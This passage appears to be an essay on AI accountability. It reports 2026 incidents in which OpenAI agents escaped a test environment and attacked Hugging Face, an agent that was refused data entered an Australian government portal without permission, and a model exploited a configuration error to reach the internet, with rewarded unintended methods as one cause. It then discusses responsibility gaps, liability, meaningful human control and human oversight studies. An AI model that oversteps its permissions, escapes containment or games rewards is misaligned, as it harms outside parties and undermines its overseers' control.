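Zillow could buy homes only as fast as people agreed to sell them, but AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can act much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, 12 days after the main attack began.

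This supports Wiener's worry that people may understand a fast machine too late to stop it. But speed does not explain the whole delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, 11 days before the attack. The staff on call could have stopped the test, but they misjudged the alert and decided that stopping was unnecessary.

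Discovery took longer in Australia. In mid-June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was refused some data, then entered an old government portal without permission. It copied unpublished statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system, but apparently no personal information. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this about eight weeks later, on 11 August. The company told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general address for reporting security flaws. About a third of the delay therefore came after OpenAI knew what had happened, and the agent's speed did not cause that part. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays within the government as well.

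Companies can shorten these delays. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the access or from its discovery.

In November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make companies report such incidents immediately. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until the law changes, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose what their agents have done.

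OpenAI also stopped some of its work to make corrections. By late August it had paused work on some models and delayed a release. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the suspension ended on 1 October. During the suspension, OpenAI had teams of agents test its defences, and it repaired the weaknesses they found.

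The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access before it resumed training, and that by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Outside evaluators had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified its repairs.

The corrections OpenAI described were mostly ordinary engineering, such as patched software, tighter network rules and better monitoring. Engineers can make and check these changes fairly quickly. But the changes limit what a model can do without removing whatever led it to attempt the actions they block.

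### Which causes came from learning

People can draw opposite lessons from these incidents because several causes coincided. Some came from learning, as nobody at OpenAI had written an instruction to attack Hugging Face. Axios reports that in one training run, models sometimes received rewards after using unintended methods, which can strengthen the habit. According to Forlini, OpenAI also found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible.

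Other causes would have been dangerous with any powerful program. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and its monitoring did not alert the researchers in charge of the test. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) distinguishes risks that come from a system's data and learned parts from risks that come from how it is used, including how many people it affects and whether they can opt out. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adds that an AI can work exactly as its makers trained it to and still create a hazard if the controls around it are inadequate. The paper uses a method developed by Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25.

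In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped the lab. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He had written all its rules, but he misjudged how often it should copy itself onto computers that already had it. Within a day, thousands of machines had slowed down or become unusable. A friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so disrupted that they arrived too late.

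The worm shows that a programmed machine can also act too fast for its maker to correct it. But programmers analyzed it within days and could identify the rule that had made it spread so aggressively. As Axios and Forlini report it, OpenAI explains its agents' behavior in terms of rewards and circumstances, not anything as specific as a line of code.

| Case | Causes that came from learning | Causes that did not |
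|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | None | Fast copying and a misjudged rule |
| Zillow, 2021 | Forecasts that missed a change in the market | Rapid buying, slow feedback and pressure to grow |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Unintended methods, some of which training had rewarded | Weak isolation, missing safeguards and a misjudged warning |
| Medicare, 2026 | An agent that carried on after a refusal | Wide access, late discovery and slow reporting |

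The harm in the Hugging Face case required both agents that strayed from their task and a badly isolated test, so it makes little sense to blame only one. Causes outside learning, such as poor isolation, are easier to remove, since a company can cut off internet access much sooner than it can make sure that training has not rewarded some other unintended method. But cutting off access will prevent more useful work as people give agents longer tasks, because many of those tasks require the access that makes a mistake dangerous.

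## Who answers for what a taught machine does

When nobody foresees a machine's error or corrects it in time, the people it harms may still want someone to answer for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for a learning machine's error.

Andreas Matthias begins with ordinary devices. If someone uses a candle properly and it burns down his house, he is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Society treats that as an accident and shares the cost.

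His argument about learning machines has five steps:

1. A person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, because its rules change while it operates.
3. The operator cannot predict it either, because no manual can describe behaviour that the machine has yet to learn.
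4. The machine cannot be responsible in their place.
5. Some harms therefore have nobody who is fairly responsible for them. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its own parameters to suit the building. Even if someone can prove that the lift's waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, it learns by trial and error, so it must make errors on the way.

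Most writers accept the fourth step, although *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues against it. The rest of the dispute is about how much control is needed for responsibility.

### The comparison with programmers

The second step is a version of the claim that teaching gives up control. Matthias describes programmers changing from coders into creators of "software organisms". He writes that the coder controls the machine in every detail and that her errors can always be found and fixed. Samuel thought a machine's intentions were its programmer's own, so he would have said the same of machines that learn and seen no gap.

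The Therac-25 case shows that Matthias overestimated how well programmers can foresee what their programs will do. AECL did not foresee the overdoses, but few people would excuse the company for that reason. So either hand-written programs create the same responsibility gap, or people can be responsible for a failure they did not foresee in detail. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that societies had already "sleepwalked into a responsibility gap" much bigger than the one AI creates.

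Matthias's argument also fits some learned systems better than others. The lift keeps learning in use, so its maker can never test the finished version. Most language models have weights that stay fixed between updates, so their makers can test the same model that customers will use. Those tests will miss some faults, but that is a practical limit, whereas the impossibility Matthias describes is one of principle.

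### Answering for the decision to release

A dog's owner cannot predict when it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite, and she chose to keep one. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) notes that several philosophers use trained animals as a model for responsibility for machines. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) makes a similar point about chance. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she chose to rely on a random process.

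This reply works because people can often foresee how many errors a machine will make without knowing which ones. Suppose 50,000 people who would repay a loan apply to a bank, and its learned scoring system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them, or 1,000 people. Nobody can name them beforehand, but a bank that has tested the system can estimate how many there will be and decide whether that number is acceptable.

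Matthias rejects statistics of this kind. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, there is no guarantee that a particular lift will. He is right about the particular lift, but we can still ask the people who accepted the other 3 per cent why they did. Matthias answers that society has no realistic choice, since simpler machines cannot explore planets or control complex traffic. His answer is much less convincing for loans, because a bank could use a readable model.

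The reply does not cover kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected. Before Betley and colleagues published their results in 2025, a company that trained a model on insecure code could hardly have expected it to talk about taking over the world, but a company that trains a model this way now has been warned. The gap therefore closes for each kind of harm as people discover it, provided they look for it. If ignorance were always an excuse, companies would have a good reason not to test their machines.

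### Paying without being at fault

Under strict liability, the law can also make someone pay for harm without finding anyone at fault. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that courts treat an AI system as an object that can cause harm, much as they treat a dog, and that strict liability helps victims when causes are hard to prove. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), strict liability moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm, which gives them a reason to take extraordinary care.

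In 1944 the Supreme Court of California heard the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress injured when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. Justice Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers should pay for such injuries even when they were not negligent, because they can insure against the risk and spread the cost over all their customers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) applies his reasoning to companies that train and deploy AI. It also suggests holding a company liable for an AI agent as it would be for an employee doing the same job, so that the company could not use the agent's "autonomy" as an excuse.

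The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants need not prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective. They can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused loan. A maker can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence leaves the responsibility gap Matthias described in the cases where his argument is strongest.

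Matthias treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, but under strict liability a victim may receive full compensation even though nobody deserves blame. Danaher describes a European Commission report on self-driving cars that lists the lack of compensation separately from the lack of anyone to blame or to give a public account of the harm. Strict liability addresses the lack of compensation, but it does not by itself produce an explanation or an apology.

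### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that machines create a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if people can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible, just as it would be if lightning struck a house.

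Lightning is a poor comparison, however, because people make these machines for profit. Tigard's account of why people hold one another responsible is more helpful. *Find the Gap* quotes him as saying that often "we want to see that the future is better than the past". On this view, a victim can reasonably demand that the makers explain what happened and change the system, even if they are not to blame. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, similarly argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm.

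In 2022, the philosopher Peter Königs challenged those who worry about responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur, and asked why they would matter. If victims receive compensation and regulators keep dangerous machines off the market, it is hard to say what else is lost. Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may suffer badly from having to choose, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare her that. But somebody still has to decide what the machine should aim for, so the burden may move to its designers.

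Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They say that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly at fault. For them, the real question is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. If they are right, Matthias was worried about the wrong thing, but the loss of foresight he described still matters, because people have to be able to estimate a risk to show that it is acceptable.

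### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent the gap by specifying what control has to involve. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely. A system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions. Ratti uses the same names for his conditions on scientific tools, but these concern moral reasons:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
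- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Having a person present is not enough, because she might just push a button whenever a light comes on. Neither condition requires anyone to explain individual weights.

The bank's scoring system estimates each applicant's chance of failing to repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent. Suppose the system gives an applicant 12 per cent, but 8 per cent when a tester changes only her postcode. Her ability to repay is the same, so the system is failing to track the reason that should decide the loan. The bank can run tests like this without understanding the network.

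Some failures of tracking are harder to find. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot tell from its records which refusals were mistakes. The pneumonia researchers had a similar problem with their records. To find out, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people its system would refuse, and accept the losses. It could also restrict the system to cases it handles well and send the others to staff. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

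Tracing can fail even if everyone at the bank is competent. The engineers may know the system's limits but assume that the loan officers make the decisions. The loan officers may accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Then nobody both understands the system and feels responsible for what it does. The Blog of the APA (2023) points out a loss for the applicant too: she can hold a human adviser to account for a wrong decision, but she probably cannot ask a computer for reasons if it gives none.

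A system can meet both conditions and still treat people unfairly. A lender might build a system that finds desperate people and charges them the most. If it does so reliably, and the lender knows and accepts this, the system is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence because someone is then clearly to blame.

### When to use a system one does not understand

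Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, put more weight on the character and experience of the person in charge. They write mainly about the military. Their default is not to use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They treat judgment as a limited resource that runs down with fatigue and stress. If a commander would otherwise run out of judgment before making all her important decisions, they think she should consider handing tasks to such a system, but only after looking for help from colleagues or more predictable programs.

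Suppose a loan officer can judge 40 applications well in a day but receives 60. If no colleague or readable program can help, she might judge 40 herself and leave 20 to the scoring system. Wood and Rebera add that someone who delegates tasks should have used almost all her capacity for judgment by the end of the day, or she has delegated too much. This rule guards against laziness and loss of skill, but it leaves the loan officer very little capacity to check the 20 decisions she handed over.

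Wood and Rebera hope that users will get to know a system as a handler knows an animal, by learning the signs that it is near its limits. Experience probably helps with familiar faults, but Go players had years of experience with KataGo before researchers found that it could not defend a ring of stones. The paper offers arguments and examples but no experiments, so it cannot show how often a wise user would notice such a fault.

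### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act turns part of this into law. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including most systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
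- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The organisation using the system must give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biological features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

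These duties were to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products that already need safety approval, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Article 14 is closer to tracing than to tracking, because it mostly covers what a person must understand and be able to do. European data protection law already limits how far a bank can have a person approve automated decisions as a formality. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

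### Whether overseers catch errors

The evidence on human overseers is mixed, and much of it is discouraging. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict, with help from a statistical model, who would repay a loan or break the conditions of bail. The participants could not judge how accurate the model was and did not rely on it more when it was right. None of them were professionals, though professionals can also do badly.

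In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The experiment had far more wrong suggestions than a hospital would tolerate, so it shows how strongly a bad suggestion can mislead a doctor but not how often this happens in practice.

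Explanations can help people notice faults in what a machine has learned. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with a system that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues had trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture the system had used, only 3 did. Relying on snow is an obvious fault once someone points it out, but many faults are harder to recognize even then.

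Overseers also do better when they have information of their own. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania in 2020, where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. The staff, who could compare the scores with the caller's account and the family's records, were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. A loan officer who sees only a score has no such information to check it against.

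An overseer can also spoil decisions that were right. If a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and the overseer corrects a share c of the errors but wrongly overrides a share s of the correct decisions, the share of wrong decisions changes by

s × (1 − e) − c × e

Suppose the scoring system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. An officer who catches 40 per cent of the errors corrects 20 of them. If she also overrides 3 per cent of the correct decisions, she adds about 28 new errors, and the bank would have made fewer errors without her. This may be fairly common. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI on their own.

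A bank could measure both shares by mixing some cases with known answers into its officers' work. Article 14 does not explicitly require this, and a bank that never does it will not know whether its overseers are useful. The officers may still be blamed when something goes wrong. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest person is held accountable for a failure of the whole system. An officer who must approve 200 scores a day without time to check them is in that position.
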